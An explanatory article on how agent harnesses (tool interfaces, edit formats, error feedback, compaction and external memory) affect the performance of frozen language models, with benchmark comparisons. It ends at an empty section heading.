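# Scaffolding and harnesses as substitutes for better models in agentic AI

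## What is a harness, and how could it replace a better model?

An AI agent is a language model combined with a program that lets it act. The program supplies instructions and tools, runs the commands that the model writes, feeds back the results and ends the run. Engineers call this program a harness; "scaffold" is an older word for the same thing. *Agentic Large Language Models* (van Duijn, van der Meer and colleagues, 2026) describes an agentic language model as a language model plus a harness. Claude Code, from Anthropic, and Codex, from OpenAI, are two well-known harnesses for programming.

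The harness can greatly affect how well an agent performs. *Towards Portable Specification of the Agent Harness* (Gertler, Novelli and Floridi, 2026) cites a test of 50 mobile programming tasks on which Claude Opus 4.5 scored 2% in the OpenCode harness and 12% in Cursor. Those scores represent only one and six completed tasks, so the sixfold ratio is weak evidence, but larger comparisons also show that the harness matters. A team that wants a more capable agent can therefore pay for a better model or keep the model and work on the harness.

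### From one call to a loop

A language model is a mathematical function with billions of adjustable numbers called weights. Each call to the model takes text as input and returns text as output. Software first splits the input into tokens, which are pieces of text from the model's vocabulary. The model computes a probability for every possible next token, the software picks one and adds it to the text, and the cycle repeats until the output is complete. Every model has a context window, which *Unrolling the Codex agent loop* (Bolin, 2026) defines as the maximum number of tokens for one call, including both input and output. Nothing carries over between calls, so if the tenth call should take account of what happened in the first, its input has to include the relevant text again.

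Developers set a model's weights in two stages of training. In pretraining, the model learns to predict the next token across an enormous body of text. In post-training, developers train it further on worked examples or by reinforcement learning, in which outputs that succeed at a task earn a reward and become more likely. Engineers can change the harness without changing the weights. A model whose weights stay the same while the harness varies is called a frozen model.

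A harness turns a model into an agent by running it in a loop, which Bolin describes for Codex. The harness assembles a prompt from standing instructions, a list of tools and the user's request, then calls the model. The model outputs either a closing message to the user or a tool call, which is a request in a fixed format such as "run this shell command". If the output is a tool call, the harness executes it, appends the result to the prompt and calls the model again, repeating until an output contains no tool call. One request can take hundreds of rounds. The model only produces text, and the harness carries out the actions that text requests, such as opening a file or running a test. Every round makes the prompt longer, so a long run would eventually overflow the context window. Codex prevents this through compaction, in which the harness replaces the history with a shorter version once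 it passes a set length.

### One bug fix, step by step

*SWE-agent* (Yang, Jimenez and colleagues, 2024) introduced an early harness for repairing software. The harness's rules are simple enough to follow through a whole run. Suppose a user reports that an equation solver misclassifies certain equations. The edit in the table below is an example from the paper, and the steps around it are what the rules would produce.

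| Step | Model | Harness |
|---|---|---|
| Start | Nothing yet | Puts the instructions, a command manual, a demonstration and the bug report into one prompt and calls the model |
| Search | Writes a line of reasoning and a command to search the code for a function name | Runs the search and returns up to 50 hits; if there are more, returns none and suggests a narrower query |
| Read | Writes a command to open the file at a certain line | Shows at most 100 lines of the 3,093-line file, with line numbers and a count of the lines above and below |
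| Edit | Writes new text for lines 404 to 407, adding a check that all powers are the same | Runs a syntax checker; shows the updated file if the edit is valid, otherwise discards the edit and returns the error with the code around it |
| Test | Writes a shell command that runs the tests | Executes it and returns the output, or a note that the command succeeded without any |
| Repeat | Writes another edit if a test fails | Shrinks every result except the last five to a single line, which keeps the prompt short |
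| Stop | Writes a command that submits the fix | Ends the run; if the cost passes $4 first, submits whatever edits exist |

The trajectory of such a run is the full record of every output, tool call and result. Anthropic's *Demystifying evals for AI agents* distinguishes the agent harness, the right-hand column here, from the evaluation harness, the outside software that assigns tasks and grades the results. SWE-bench, the benchmark Yang and colleagues used, has 2,294 tasks from 12 Python projects, and a fix counts only if all the tests for that task pass.

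All the insight into a bug comes from the model, but the harness determines whether a mistake wastes one round or the whole run. According to *Finding the Right Fit* (2026), a comparison of models and harnesses across several kinds of task, models start almost all repairs of their own errors without prompting, so recovery often depends on whether the failure is reported back in a form the model can use. In a shell with no time limit, a hung command returns nothing for the model to work from.

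### The parts of a harness

There is no agreed list of parts. Gertler and colleagues count eight and Guo, Hao and colleagues (2026), in *From Question Answering to Task Completion*, count six, largely by cutting the same functions in different places. Most agents for coding or research have some version of these:

- Instructions, the standing text about the job and its rules, often in a file that the project's developers maintain.
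- Tools, the actions open to the model. Each has a name, a description and a list of arguments.
- Context and memory. Context is what the harness puts into a given call; memory is what it keeps outside the call, in files or a database, for later calls or later sessions.
- Planning, meaning rules or tools that break a task into steps and keep track of them. Codex has a tool that does nothing except update a written plan.
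- Subagents, separate model runs with their own context, to which the main agent hands part of the task.
- Checks, such as a syntax checker, a test suite or a second model run that reviews the work.
- Retry and stopping rules, which cover malformed commands and timeouts and set the limit of rounds, time or money at which a run ends.

Most harnesses also restrict the agent. A sandbox limits access to files and network connections, and permission rules determine which actions need a person's approval. Gertler and colleagues exclude the model's weights, its training data, and the environment, such as the codebase under repair, from the harness. They concede the boundary is not always sharp. A team that adds a fast test script to its codebase for the agent's benefit has both changed the environment and given the agent a new tool.

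### Scoring a model and a harness together

Kim, Seo and colleagues (2026), in *Elicitation or Expansion?*, write the expected score of a model $M$ in a harness $H$ as

$$J(M, H) = \mathbb{E}_{x \sim X,\ \tau \sim \pi_{M,H}(\cdot \mid x)}\,[\,r(\tau, x)\,].$$

Here $x$ is a task from a collection $X$, $\tau$ is the agent's trajectory on that task, and $r$ is the trajectory's grade, usually 1 for success and 0 for failure. The same agent can produce different trajectories on the same task, and $\pi_{M,H}$ is the probability distribution over them. $J$ is the average grade over tasks and runs. Improving $H$ with $M$ fixed means looking for a harness that raises $J$ without changing the model's weights. Engineers can do this by hand or leave the search to another model (harness optimisation). Improving $M$ with $H$ fixed means post-training the model or replacing it with a different one.

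Yang and colleagues did the first of these on a 300-task subset of SWE-bench. GPT-4 Turbo solved 11.0% of the tasks with a plain command line and 18.0% in SWE-agent. On the full benchmark, they also varied the model. Claude 3 Opus solved 3.79% and GPT-4 Turbo 1.31% with an older method, in which a search program picked out likely files and the model wrote a patch without any loop. In SWE-agent the order reversed, with 12.47% for GPT-4 Turbo and 10.46% for Claude 3 Opus, so which model was better depended on the harness. Yang and colleagues had developed SWE-agent with GPT-4 Turbo, which probably accounts for part of the reversal. Mu and Shen (2026), in *Your Policy Is Secretly a Harness*, describe a more general problem, which is that comparing harnesses with one fixed model mixes what each harness offers with how well that model uses it.

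### One attempt or many

When $r$ is 1 or 0, $J$ is the same thing as pass@1, the average share of tasks that an agent solves in a single attempt. The companion measure pass@k, or coverage, is the expected share of tasks that it solves at least once in $k$ attempts. If the agent solves task $i$ with probability $p_i$ each time, and the attempts are independent, then all $k$ attempts fail with probability $(1-p_i)^k$, and over $N$ tasks

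$$\text{pass@}k = \frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N}\left[1-(1-p_i)^k\right].$$

Two agents with the same pass@1 can differ widely in coverage. On a test of two tasks, one agent might solve each task half the time, while another always solves the easy task and never the hard one. Both have a pass@1 of 50%. After ten attempts at each task, the first agent's expected coverage is 99.9%, while the second's is still 50%.

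The true $p_i$ is unknown, so researchers have to estimate it. In *Evaluating Large Language Models Trained on Code*, Chen, Tworek and colleagues (2021) make $n$ attempts at each task, count the $c$ successes and compute the unbiased estimate $1-\binom{n-c}{k}/\binom{n}{k}$. This is the chance that $k$ attempts drawn at random from the $n$ on record include at least one success. Putting $c/n$ into the formula for independent attempts gives too low an estimate on average. With 2 successes in 10 attempts and $k=5$, for example, it gives 0.67, while the unbiased estimate is 0.78.

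A high pass@k is less useful if nobody can tell which attempt succeeded. Chen and colleagues tested Codex-S (an early OpenAI model for code, not the present-day harness) on 164 short programming problems. It solved 37.7% in a single attempt, and at least one of 100 attempts was correct for 77.5%. When they kept only the attempt to which the model had assigned the highest average probability, it solved 44.5%. Pass@k therefore measures how often an agent would succeed if it had a perfect checker. For services that have to be right every time, Anthropic recommends a stricter measure, pass^k, the probability that all $k$ attempts succeed. An agent that succeeds 75% of the time succeeds three times in a row only 42% of the time.

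### Three meanings of "substitute"

A harness can stand in for a better model because the same capability can come from different sources. *Work Agents* (2026) lists four: training, retrieved text, reusable written skills, and control code. For example, developers could train a model until it multiplies long numbers reliably, or the harness could run a line of Python that the model writes. *Code as Agent Harness* (Fu, Wei and colleagues, 2026) describes this as a division of labour in which the model proposes a procedure and the harness executes it. This works only if the model can do the remaining part, which here is writing the right line of Python.

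The claim that a harness can replace a better model has three versions, which need different evidence. The most common is that a weaker model in a good harness scores at least as well as a stronger model in an ordinary one, so that $J(M_{\text{weak}}, H_{\text{good}}) \geq J(M_{\text{strong}}, H_{\text{ordinary}})$. A more demanding version is that the weaker model, given enough attempts, can solve every task the stronger one can. The usual test is pass@k at a large $k$, but two agents with equal pass@k may solve different tasks. The third version is that the weaker model reaches the same result for less money or time, counting every extra call the harness makes.

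A better harness can help a smaller model beat a larger one on a single attempt without letting it solve a wider range of tasks. On LawBench, which tests the prediction of criminal charges, Kim and colleagues put the smaller GPT-OSS-20B in an optimised harness and the larger GPT-OSS-120B in a basic one. The smaller model led by 16 points at pass@1, the success rate on a single attempt. After 64 attempts, that lead had disappeared, with the smaller model having solved 56% of the cases and the larger model 60%. The test had only 100 cases, so the four-case difference is too small to show that the smaller model was worse. Kim and colleagues use "elicitation" for more frequent success on tasks a model can already solve, and "expansion" for success on a broader range of tasks.

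Cost also doesn't always rise in proportion to score. Gertler and colleagues cite a comparison in which one model, working as a single agent, took 20 minutes and $9 to produce a broken computer game. In a fuller harness with several agents, the same model produced a working game in six hours for $200. A model several times more expensive would still have cost less than the harness if it had built a working game in one attempt. *Finding the Right Fit* also reports that spending more doesn't guarantee a higher score. In its comparison, the same model could cost several times more in one harness than in another.

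### From ReAct to harness engineering

The loop that is now standard dates from 2022. In *ReAct*, Yao, Zhao and colleagues (2022) gave a frozen Google model, PaLM-540B, a few worked examples that alternated written thoughts with actions and their results. For factual questions, the model could search for a Wikipedia page, look up a phrase on it, or finish with an answer. ReAct did better than reasoning without actions at checking factual claims (60.9% against 56.3%) but worse on questions that combine several facts (27.4% against 29.4%). It was most successful in interactive tasks such as the text game ALFWorld, where it beat systems trained for the game by 34 points. *On the Brittle Foundations of ReAct Prompting for Agentic Large Language Models* (2024) later disputed the reason for this success, attributing performance in such tasks to the close similarity between the worked examples and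 the test problems.

In 2023 programmers began to wrap GPT-4 in a loop that let it run towards an open-ended goal with little supervision. AutoGPT was the best-known of these projects. A general-purpose loop could leave much of a model's ability unused. Gertler and colleagues report that GPT-4o solved 6.7% of the hard tasks in CORE-Bench, a test of reproducing published research, under AutoGPT, and 21.5% in a harness written for that benchmark. SWE-agent followed in 2024, and Guo and colleagues credit it with being the first to show empirically that interface design matters even when the model stays the same.

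The practice got its name in February 2026. In *My AI Adoption Journey*, the programmer Mitchell Hashimoto (2026) used "harness engineering" to describe his habit of adding a line to an agent's instructions or writing a new script whenever it made a mistake, so that it would not make that mistake again. Six days later OpenAI published *Harness engineering* (Lopopolo, 2026), an account of a software product with about a million lines of code, none of them written by hand. When the agent failed, the engineers asked which capability was missing and had the agent build it. *Harness Engineering*, a commentary on the website of the software author Martin Fowler, notes that the text of OpenAI's article uses the word "harness" only once, and suggests that the title may have been an afterthought inspired by Hashimoto. By then, models and harnesses were already being developed together. Willison (2026)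 quotes an OpenAI engineer on how the company trains its Codex models with the Codex harness present, so that tool use and compaction are part of what the weights encode. Such a model is already fitted to one particular $H$ when users receive it.

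## How do tools and their interfaces change what a model can do?

A tool call is an exchange of text between a model and its harness. Model Context Protocol's *Tools* (2026) sets out one widely used format for it. The protocol, MCP for short, is an open standard that Anthropic launched in November 2024 so that developers could connect agents to outside services without writing new software for every pair. The specification's running example is a weather lookup:

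1. The harness puts a description of the tool into the prompt. It contains a name (`get_weather`), a sentence about what the tool does, and a schema, which is a machine-readable list of the arguments and their types. This tool takes one argument, a city name or zip code.
2. The model outputs a structured request, with the name `get_weather` and the argument "New York".
3. Software checks the request against the schema and rejects it if, say, the location is missing.
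4. The harness runs the tool. Under MCP it forwards the request to a server, a separate program that offers a set of tools and does the actual lookup.
5. The result comes back as text ("Temperature: 72°F"), which the harness appends to the prompt.

A schema doesn't fully specify how to call a tool. For a tool that files support tickets, it can require a due date as text without specifying whether to write 2024-11-06 or Nov 6, 2024. Anthropic's *Introducing advanced tool use on the Claude Developer Platform* recommends adding a few sample calls to the tool's description. In the company's internal tests, this raised accuracy on complex arguments from 72% to 90%, though the article doesn't give the number of tasks.

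MCP also doesn't carry information from one call to the next. A shopping tool therefore returns a basket number, and the model has to copy that number into every later request. If the number is no longer in the prompt, the agent can't reach the basket, even though it still exists on the server.

The weather tool gives a model information that training can't, such as today's temperature in New York, so a better model couldn't replace it. A Python interpreter adds exact computation, such as long multiplication, and does substitute for a model trained to do the arithmetic itself. A tool that books a flight or overwrites a file lets the model act, which even the best model can't do on its own.

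### The same powers through a different interface

A Linux command line can already search, read, edit and run almost anything on a computer, so SWE-agent's special commands gave GPT-4 Turbo no new abilities. SWE-agent's seven-point lead over the plain command line must therefore come from the interface through which the model used the abilities it already had. To find the source of the gain, Yang and colleagues changed one part of the harness at a time on the same 300 tasks.

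| Part changed | Variant | Tasks solved |
|---|---|---|
| None | SWE-agent as designed | 18.0% |
| Editing | Edit command without the syntax check | 15.0% |
| Editing | No edit command, only the shell's own utilities | 10.3% |
| Search | No special search commands | 15.7% |
| Search | Results shown one at a time | 12.0% |
| File viewer | 30 lines at a time instead of 100 | 14.3% |
| File viewer | The whole file | 12.7% |
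| History | All past results kept in full | 15.0% |
| Demonstration | None | 16.3% |

One percentage point is three tasks, so the three-point differences could easily be due to chance. Removing the edit command hurt performance most. Without it, the model had to rewrite whole files or use the `sed` utility, which is clumsy for multi-line changes, and neither method shows the changed file afterwards.

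Yang and colleagues modelled one search tool, which showed results one at a time, on editors that people use. Surprisingly, the agent did worse with it than with no search tool. It tended to page through every match until it used up its budget or context window, whereas a person would have glanced at a few and tried a narrower query.

The syntax check matters because failed edits often come one after another. In 51.7% of runs on the full benchmark, at least one edit failed. An attempted edit had a 90.5% chance of eventually succeeding, but only 57.2% after one failure. Part of that drop is probably because harder edits are more likely to fail on the first try. Yang and colleagues also had GPT-4o sort the unsolved tasks by cause, and its labels matched their own 87% of the time on a sample. Cascades of failed edits accounted for 23.4% of the failures, and fixes that were wrong or too narrow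 accounted for 52.0%, so even a perfect edit tool would have left most of the failures in place.

### One changed tool, sixteen models

Editing was still a weak point for many models two years later. Can Bölük (2026), in *I Improved 15 LLMs at Coding in One Afternoon*, tested three edit tools in oh-my-pi, an open-source harness that he maintains. (The text counts sixteen models.)

- With *patch*, the format Codex uses, the model writes a block of text that describes the changes under strict layout rules.
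- With *replace*, the format in Claude Code, the model quotes the old text exactly, including every space, and then gives the new text. The harness rejects the edit if the old text appears nowhere in the file or more than once.
- With *hashline*, Bölük's own format, every line that the model reads comes with a line number and a short code computed from the line's content, such as 2:f1. The model can then write "replace line 2:f1" without quoting anything. If the file has changed in the meantime, the codes should no longer match and the harness rejects the edit.

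Bölük took random files from React, a JavaScript library, and added a small mechanical bug to each, such as a flipped true/false value or a deleted early return. A typical task named the file and the function and described the bug in plain English. Bölük ran each of the 180 tasks three times, each time in a fresh session, and compared the result with the original file, so a correct repair that differed from the original could count as a failure.

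Patch was the worst edit format for nearly every model, and hashline equalled or beat replace for most. Grok Code Fast 1's score rose from 6.7% to 68.3% once it no longer had to write patches. The harness rejected 50.7% of the patches from Grok 4 and 46.2% of those from GLM-4.7. Grok 4 Fast produced 61% fewer output tokens with hashline because it stopped retrying failed edits. Gemini 3 Flash scored 78.3% with hashline, 5 points above the best alternative. The whole benchmark cost about $300.

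The tenfold gain mostly reflects how badly a format built around OpenAI's models suits another company's model. Bölük reports gains of 5 to 14 points for Google's models, which are a better guide to what a team with a reasonable edit tool might expect. The tasks also include the bug's location, so they test only the mechanics of editing, and the gain should be smaller where finding the bug is the hard part.

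*Hashline vs Replace*, a small retest by the developer nwyin, got a different result. It ran three models on 20 tasks in each of three programming languages, with one attempt per task. Replace did better for all three models in Python, with the largest gap for Gemini 3 Flash, which scored 95% with Replace and 70% with Hashline. The two formats were about level in TypeScript and Rust. With only 20 tasks per language, each task is worth five percentage points, so most of these differences mean little. nwyin also examined 20 failed edits and found that stray spaces caused only one, while in about eleven the model had invented the text it was supposed to quote. The retest also suggests another explanation for Bölük's result, that his harness fed type errors back to the model, which could use them to correct its edits.

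Together, the two tests suggest that the edit format matters a great deal when a model can't produce it and only modestly otherwise. Bölük cites an older result with the same pattern from Aider, another coding harness. Changing the format raised GPT-4 Turbo's score from 26% to 59%, while GPT-3.5 scored only 19% with the better format because it couldn't reliably write valid edits. Developers keep looking for alternatives. In *CODESTRUCT*, Kim, Hsu and colleagues (2026) have the agent work on named units of a program, such as functions, instead of stretches of text.

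### Errors that a model can use

Suppose an agent books flights with a tool whose schema requires departure dates as dd/mm/yyyy. The user wants to fly on 12 December, and the model, which has no clock, writes 12/12/2024 when the year is 2025. The request passes the schema because the format is right, but the server rejects it because the date is in the past, a condition the schema cannot express.

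Under MCP's older, ambiguous rules, the server could report a date in the past as a protocol error with the message "Invalid params". According to *Input Validation Errors as Tool Execution Errors* (fredericbarthelet, 2025), the harness caught this error and did not pass it to the model, so the model tried again with another past date. Cursor typically sent the same request three times without receiving any information about the cause. In the proposed fix, the server returns an ordinary tool result, marked as an error, with the text "Dates must be in the future. Current date is 08/08/2025". The harness adds this to the prompt, and the next request has the right year. The proposal gives no measured success rates, but the mechanism is hard to dispute, since a model cannot respond to text that never reaches it. The change entered the official Model Context Protocol (2025) that November.

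The same principle applies to other failures, but the right message depends on what the model can do about them. For a malformed call, Anthropic's *Handle tool calls* suggests naming the fault, as in "Missing required 'location' parameter". Claude will then usually retry two or three times with corrections before giving up. If the weather service is down, changing the arguments won't help, so the message should state that the service is unavailable. The model can then tell the user or find another route. Once the model has produced a valid command, SWE-agent deletes all the earlier error messages except the first so that old mistakes don't fill the prompt.

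Timeouts need more care, because a command that times out may have done part of its work. A useful result gives the time limit, any output so far, and whether the process is still running. If the tool returns only "failed", the model might repeat a payment that has already gone through.

### Four ways to organise many tools

The simplest arrangement is a set of structured tools with every description in the prompt from the start, but it scales badly. Anthropic gives the example of an agent connected to five common workplace services, whose 58 tools take up about 55,000 tokens before the user has asked for anything. Some of Anthropic's own setups have reached 134,000. Tool results also take up space. To copy the transcript of a two-hour sales meeting from Google Drive into a customer database, the model has to read it and then write it all out again. Anthropic estimates that this adds about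 50,000 tokens, with a risk of copying mistakes.

Tool search keeps most tool descriptions out of the prompt, which contains a search tool and perhaps the three to five tools the agent uses most. When the model searches for "github", the harness loads only the few matching descriptions.

Tool results also take up space in the context window, and developers can reduce this by letting the model call tools from code. Suppose a model has to find which members of a 20-person team exceeded their travel budget. With ordinary calls, it requests each person's expenses, receives more than 2,000 lines of receipts, and adds them up in text. With code, it writes a short script that fetches and sums the expenses, compares the totals with the limits, and prints two or three names, which are the only results that enter the context window.

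Cloudflare's *Code Mode* gives agents access to the company's whole API, which has over 2,500 operations (InfoQ, 2026), through two tools. The model uses `search` to find the operations it needs and `execute` to run a script that uses them. OpenAI added tool search to its own API with GPT-5.4 and tested it, according to VentureBeat.

| Source | Change | Tokens | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | All descriptions → tool search | 77,000 → 8,700 before work begins | Opus 4: 49% → 74%; Opus 4.5: 79.5% → 88.1% |
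| VentureBeat, on OpenAI's 250 tasks with 36 servers | All descriptions → tool search | 47% fewer in total | Unchanged |
| Anthropic | Direct calls → calls from code | 43,588 → 27,297 on average | 25.6% → 28.5% and 46.5% → 51.2% on two tests |
| Anthropic | Direct calls → calls from code | 150,000 → 2,000 in one example | Not given |
| Cloudflare | One tool per operation → search and code | 1.17 million → about 1,000 | Not given |

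All these figures come from companies describing their own products. The two largest savings are the least informative because they compare sizes and don't measure completed tasks. Nobody would have run Cloudflare's baseline of 1.17 million tokens, which would not fit into the context windows of the leading models at the time. The 37% saving in the third row is an average over complex research tasks and is probably closer to what a typical user would get. Tool search made a large difference to accuracy in Anthropic's tests and none in OpenAI's. The models and tasks were different, and a model that copes well with a long list of tools has little to gain from a shorter one.

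Both methods have drawbacks. Search adds a step, and it can miss a tool with a vague name such as `query_db_orders`. Code written by a model needs a sandbox, resource limits and monitoring. A script is the wrong choice when the model should read the material itself, for instance to judge the tone of customer complaints.

### When more tools hurt, and why a command line can be enough

Extra tools do harm when their descriptions crowd the prompt or when the model can't tell them apart. The most common failures Anthropic reports are calling the wrong tool and passing the wrong arguments, especially when tools have names as similar as `notification-send-user` and `notification-send-channel`. Anthropic's *Writing effective tools for agents* traces many such problems to developers who turn every function of an existing program into a tool. A conventional program can go through a whole address book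 with very little computation, but a model has to read every entry. A tool that searches the contacts is therefore better than one that lists them, and a single tool that finds a free slot and books the meeting can replace three tools for users, events and bookings.

Trimming tool results can also go too far. In one of Anthropic's examples, a short version of a Slack thread takes 72 tokens and the full version 206, but the short one leaves out the identifiers the model needs to fetch the replies. The company suggests letting the model choose which version to get.

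A plain command line avoids much of this trouble. It is one tool with a short description, and its standard programs appear many times in a model's pretraining data. If a program is unfamiliar, the agent can print its help text, loading the description only when needed. One command can also filter another's output before any of it reaches the prompt, much as a script does. Willison (2025), in *Code execution with MCP*, writes that he no longer uses MCP with coding agents because command-line utilities and software libraries do the same job more effectively.

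That is one programmer's preference, not a measurement, but there is good reason to expect strong models to do well with so little. The 2024 case against the shell was that its commands have dozens of options, its multi-line edits are awkward, and it often gives no feedback after a change. A model with enough practice can handle all three problems by choosing the right options and checking the file after each edit. Developers have since trained models on this kind of work, in Codex and other harnesses. Anthropic also observes that models tend to perform better with formats that match their training data, which favours a decades-old command language over a new tool.

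The argument is strongest for programming, where the files and programs are already on the machine. A company's booking system may have no command-line program, so the agent would need another tool to reach it. A shell also gives the agent broad access, since a shell command can usually read any credentials that its user account can. In Cloudflare's design, the model's code can send requests to the service but never receives the login credentials.

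## How does memory management extend work beyond the context window?

An agent on a long task eventually fills its context window. If each step adds 3,000 tokens to the prompt, a 200,000-token window has room for only 66 steps, and a 200-step run would need 600,000 tokens. The harness therefore has to control what each prompt includes and where the rest is stored.

Memory within a task keeps a long run going by fitting the useful part of its history into the window. Memory across tasks carries facts or lessons into later sessions, which a frozen model can't do through its weights. Wei, Guan and colleagues (2026), in *Self-Evolving Agent Harness*, accordingly list compaction and persistent memory as separate functions of a harness. The main mechanisms are:

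| Mechanism | What the harness keeps | Who decides what the model sees | What can go missing |
|---|---|---|---|
| Clearing tool results | The most recent results | A fixed rule in the harness | Older results, unless the agent repeats the call |
| Compaction | A summary, often with the last few steps | The harness picks the moment, the model writes the summary | Details outside the summary |
| Note files | Text by the model or a person | The harness loads some files, the model opens others | Anything nobody wrote down |
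| Retrieval | Entries in an external store | A search program | Entries that the search misses |
| Playbook | Lessons from earlier tasks | The model writes them, the harness puts them in the prompt | The circumstances behind each lesson |
| Context as data | The complete text, in a file or variable | The model, through code | Nothing from the store, but the model may never look at the right part |

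### Trouble before the window is full

Models pick up information near the beginning and end of a long prompt but tend to miss some in the middle. *Beyond Memory Leaderboards* (2026) gives this as a reason why a million-token window may be a poor substitute for selected memory.

*LOCA-bench* (Zeng, Huang and He, 2026) measured the decline in agents by varying how much material they had to read in 15 tasks, such as collecting exam dates from a course website and emails into a spreadsheet. GPT-5.2 succeeded in 72.0% of runs with 8,000 tokens of material and 38.7% with 128,000. Its runs at the longer setting averaged 141,000 tokens, far below its 400,000-token window, so overflow can't explain most of the drop. Some of the drop probably reflects extra work, since more courses mean more exams to record. But the long runs also contained errors that were rare in short ones. One agent fetched the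 first 100 products from a catalogue of more than 200, found no match and stopped. Another read a machine's vibration as 1.61 and later recorded it as 2.46.

The size of the problem depends on the model and the task. *MemDelta* (2026) compared prompts containing a whole chat history of about 115,000 tokens with prompts containing only retrieved passages. Retrieval scored 31 points higher with a Claude Sonnet model and 14 points lower with a Gemini Flash model. Most of Sonnet's errors with the full history were replies that the information was missing when it was there. As for tasks, *Recursive Language Models* (Zhang, Kraska and Khattab, 2025) notes that leading models can reliably find one phrase among a million tokens. Yet GPT-5 scored 0.1% on questions that depended on almost every pair of entries in a text of only 32,000 tokens.

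### A 200-step run under two policies

Suppose each of the 200 steps adds 500 tokens of model output and a 2,500-token tool result, and ignore the standing instructions for simplicity.

Under a clearing policy, the harness might keep all the model's outputs but only the latest 20 tool results. At the end of the run the prompt contains

$$200 \times 500 + 20 \times 2{,}500 = 150{,}000 \text{ tokens},$$

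which fits. The harness has deleted 180 results, and the agent has to repeat a call if it needs one of them again. The policy also only postpones the overflow, because the model's own output keeps accumulating and fills the window after 300 steps.

Under a compaction policy, when the prompt reaches 150,000 tokens, the harness might have the model write a 6,000-token summary of everything except the last eight steps. The run then continues with the summary and those eight steps, 30,000 tokens in total. *CompactionRL* (2026) also combines a summary with a short stretch of recent history. In the example, compaction happens after steps 50, 90, 130 and 170, and the run ends with 120,000 tokens in the prompt, though it could continue indefinitely.

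Compaction loses detail because it reduces 126,000 tokens to 6,000 each time. Each compaction after the first also summarises the previous summary, as *RECAP* (2026) describes, so a fact from step 10 has to survive four rewrites. If each rewrite independently has a 90% chance of keeping the fact, it has a 66% chance of surviving all four. Both *RECAP* and *CompactionRL* train models to work with such summaries.

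### What summaries lose

At step 50, neither the harness nor the model can predict with certainty which details will matter at step 150. Older harnesses dropped text by age or type, and *Slipstream* (2026) points out that this fails when a seemingly incidental detail is needed later. Compaction has since become the dominant approach, but it still requires guessing which details to keep in the summary.

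*Towards Reliable Context Compression for Long-Horizon Agents* (Min, Wu and colleagues, 2026) measured the loss on AppWorld, a benchmark in which agents operate simulated apps through code. The study limited the history to 4,096 tokens and ran 168 tasks twice.

| History in the prompt | MiniMax-M3 | Kimi-K2.7-Code |
|---|---|---|
| Complete | 85.7% | 82.7% |
| Oldest steps dropped | 63.7% | 58.3% |
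| Summary, standard prompt from the OpenClaw harness | 71.4% | 46.1% |
| Summary, optimised prompt | 77.1% | 84.5% |

With Kimi, the standard summaries worked less well than deleting old steps. Missing facts can't fully explain this, because the agents could look up almost anything again in the apps. To isolate the effect, Min and colleagues restored the apps to their exact state at 590 compaction points and let the MiniMax agent continue with either the detailed history or the summary. With the summary, more of its calls failed and it repeated more of its earlier calls. The researchers suggest that a summary can preserve facts but make it unclear how far the agent has got.

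They used the same test to improve the summaries. For each of 12 compaction points, they compared three candidate summaries by counting the failed or repeated actions that followed, then had a model revise the summary prompt to favour what the better summaries had in common. The new prompt, developed with MiniMax-M3, worked even better with Kimi. But the 4,096-token limit is tiny, and an agent with a 200,000-token window compacts far less often and probably loses less.

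### Notes and external stores

A note can preserve a detail exactly if the agent recognises its importance at the time. *NorthCUA Technical Report* (2026) describes an agent that operates a computer and has a tool for noting facts, constraints, decisions, lessons and unfinished work. The harness stores the notes separately from the compaction summary, and a new note can replace an outdated one.

Zeng and colleagues tested a similar tool, which lets the model create and edit memory files, with 128,000 tokens of material. GPT-5.2's score rose from 38.7% to 44.0% with the tool and fell to 36.0% with compaction, differences of only four and two runs out of 75. Compaction also started only at 200,000 tokens, which many runs probably never reached. DeepSeek-V3.2 did slightly worse with the memory tool, so having one doesn't ensure that a model takes useful notes. Calling tools from code, which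 keeps bulky results out of the prompt, helped both models more, raising GPT-5.2 to 49.3% and DeepSeek from 10.7% to 24.0%.

Notes also have to get back into the prompt. *Memorix* (2026) explains that harnesses load rule files such as AGENTS.md in full before the loop starts, whereas the model has to open ordinary files itself. Loading everything becomes impractical as notes pile up. In *Magnolia* (2026), an agent system for computational chemistry, the lessons from a two-month campaign came to about 160,000 tokens.

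Retrieval fetches only the entries that seem relevant. For agents, the idea goes back to MemGPT (2023), which *When Your Agent Opens the Chat App* (2026) describes as paging information between the context and an external store, much as an operating system moves data between working memory and disk. A typical system divides the history into entries, searches them by keyword or similarity of meaning, and adds the best matches to the prompt. Some products, such as Mem0 and Zep, first have a model extract facts and store only those. This makes the store more compact, but the model has to choose what matters before anyone has asked a question.

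The choice of what to store limits every model that later reads the memory, because even a better model can't recover a fact that was never stored. In *MemoryTax*, Peng (2026) tested Zep, a memory system that arranges facts in a graph, on questions about a long conversation. Claude Opus 5.5 answered 87% of the questions correctly from a graph it had written itself and 45% from one written by the much weaker GPT-4o-mini.

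### Giving the model its context as data

Zhang, Kraska and Khattab avoid choosing in advance by keeping the entire text outside the prompt. Their recursive language model works as follows:

1. The harness loads the text into a variable in a Python session. It tells the model only how long the text is, how it begins and how to access it.
2. The model writes code to inspect the text, for instance by searching for a name or splitting it into sections.
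3. The code can call a language model on each section in a loop and save the answers in other variables.
4. The harness returns only a short extract of what the code prints, so the main model's window fills slowly.
5. The run ends when the code puts an answer in a designated variable.

The researchers used GPT-5 as the main model and GPT-5-mini for the calls on sections of the text. They compared this setup with compaction, with giving GPT-5 the text directly, and with OpenCode, an ordinary coding agent that had the text in a file.

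| Method | Code questions (23,000–4.2 million tokens) | Research questions (6–11 million) | Questions about nearly every line (131,000) | Questions about nearly every pair (32,000) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Text in the prompt | 24.0 | 0.0 | 44.0 | 0.1 |
| Compaction | 58.0 | 70.5 | 46.0 | 0.1 |
| OpenCode with a file | 64.0 | 94.0 | 52.0 | 4.8 |
| Recursive model, no calls on sections | 58.0 | 88.0 | 36.0 | 43.9 |
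| Recursive model | 62.0 | 91.3 | 56.0 | 58.0 |

For the code and research questions, most of the benefit comes from moving the text out of the prompt, and OpenCode did slightly better than the recursive model. Recursive calls help when the answer depends on nearly all of the text. Summaries don't work for the questions about pairs because they can safely leave out almost nothing. The compaction baseline was also at some disadvantage because the researchers had the small GPT-5-nano write its summaries to save money. The recursive method needs a model that codes reliably. Qwen3-Coder reached only 23.1 on the pair questions, and its code had far more syntax errors than GPT-5's.

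### Learning from earlier tasks

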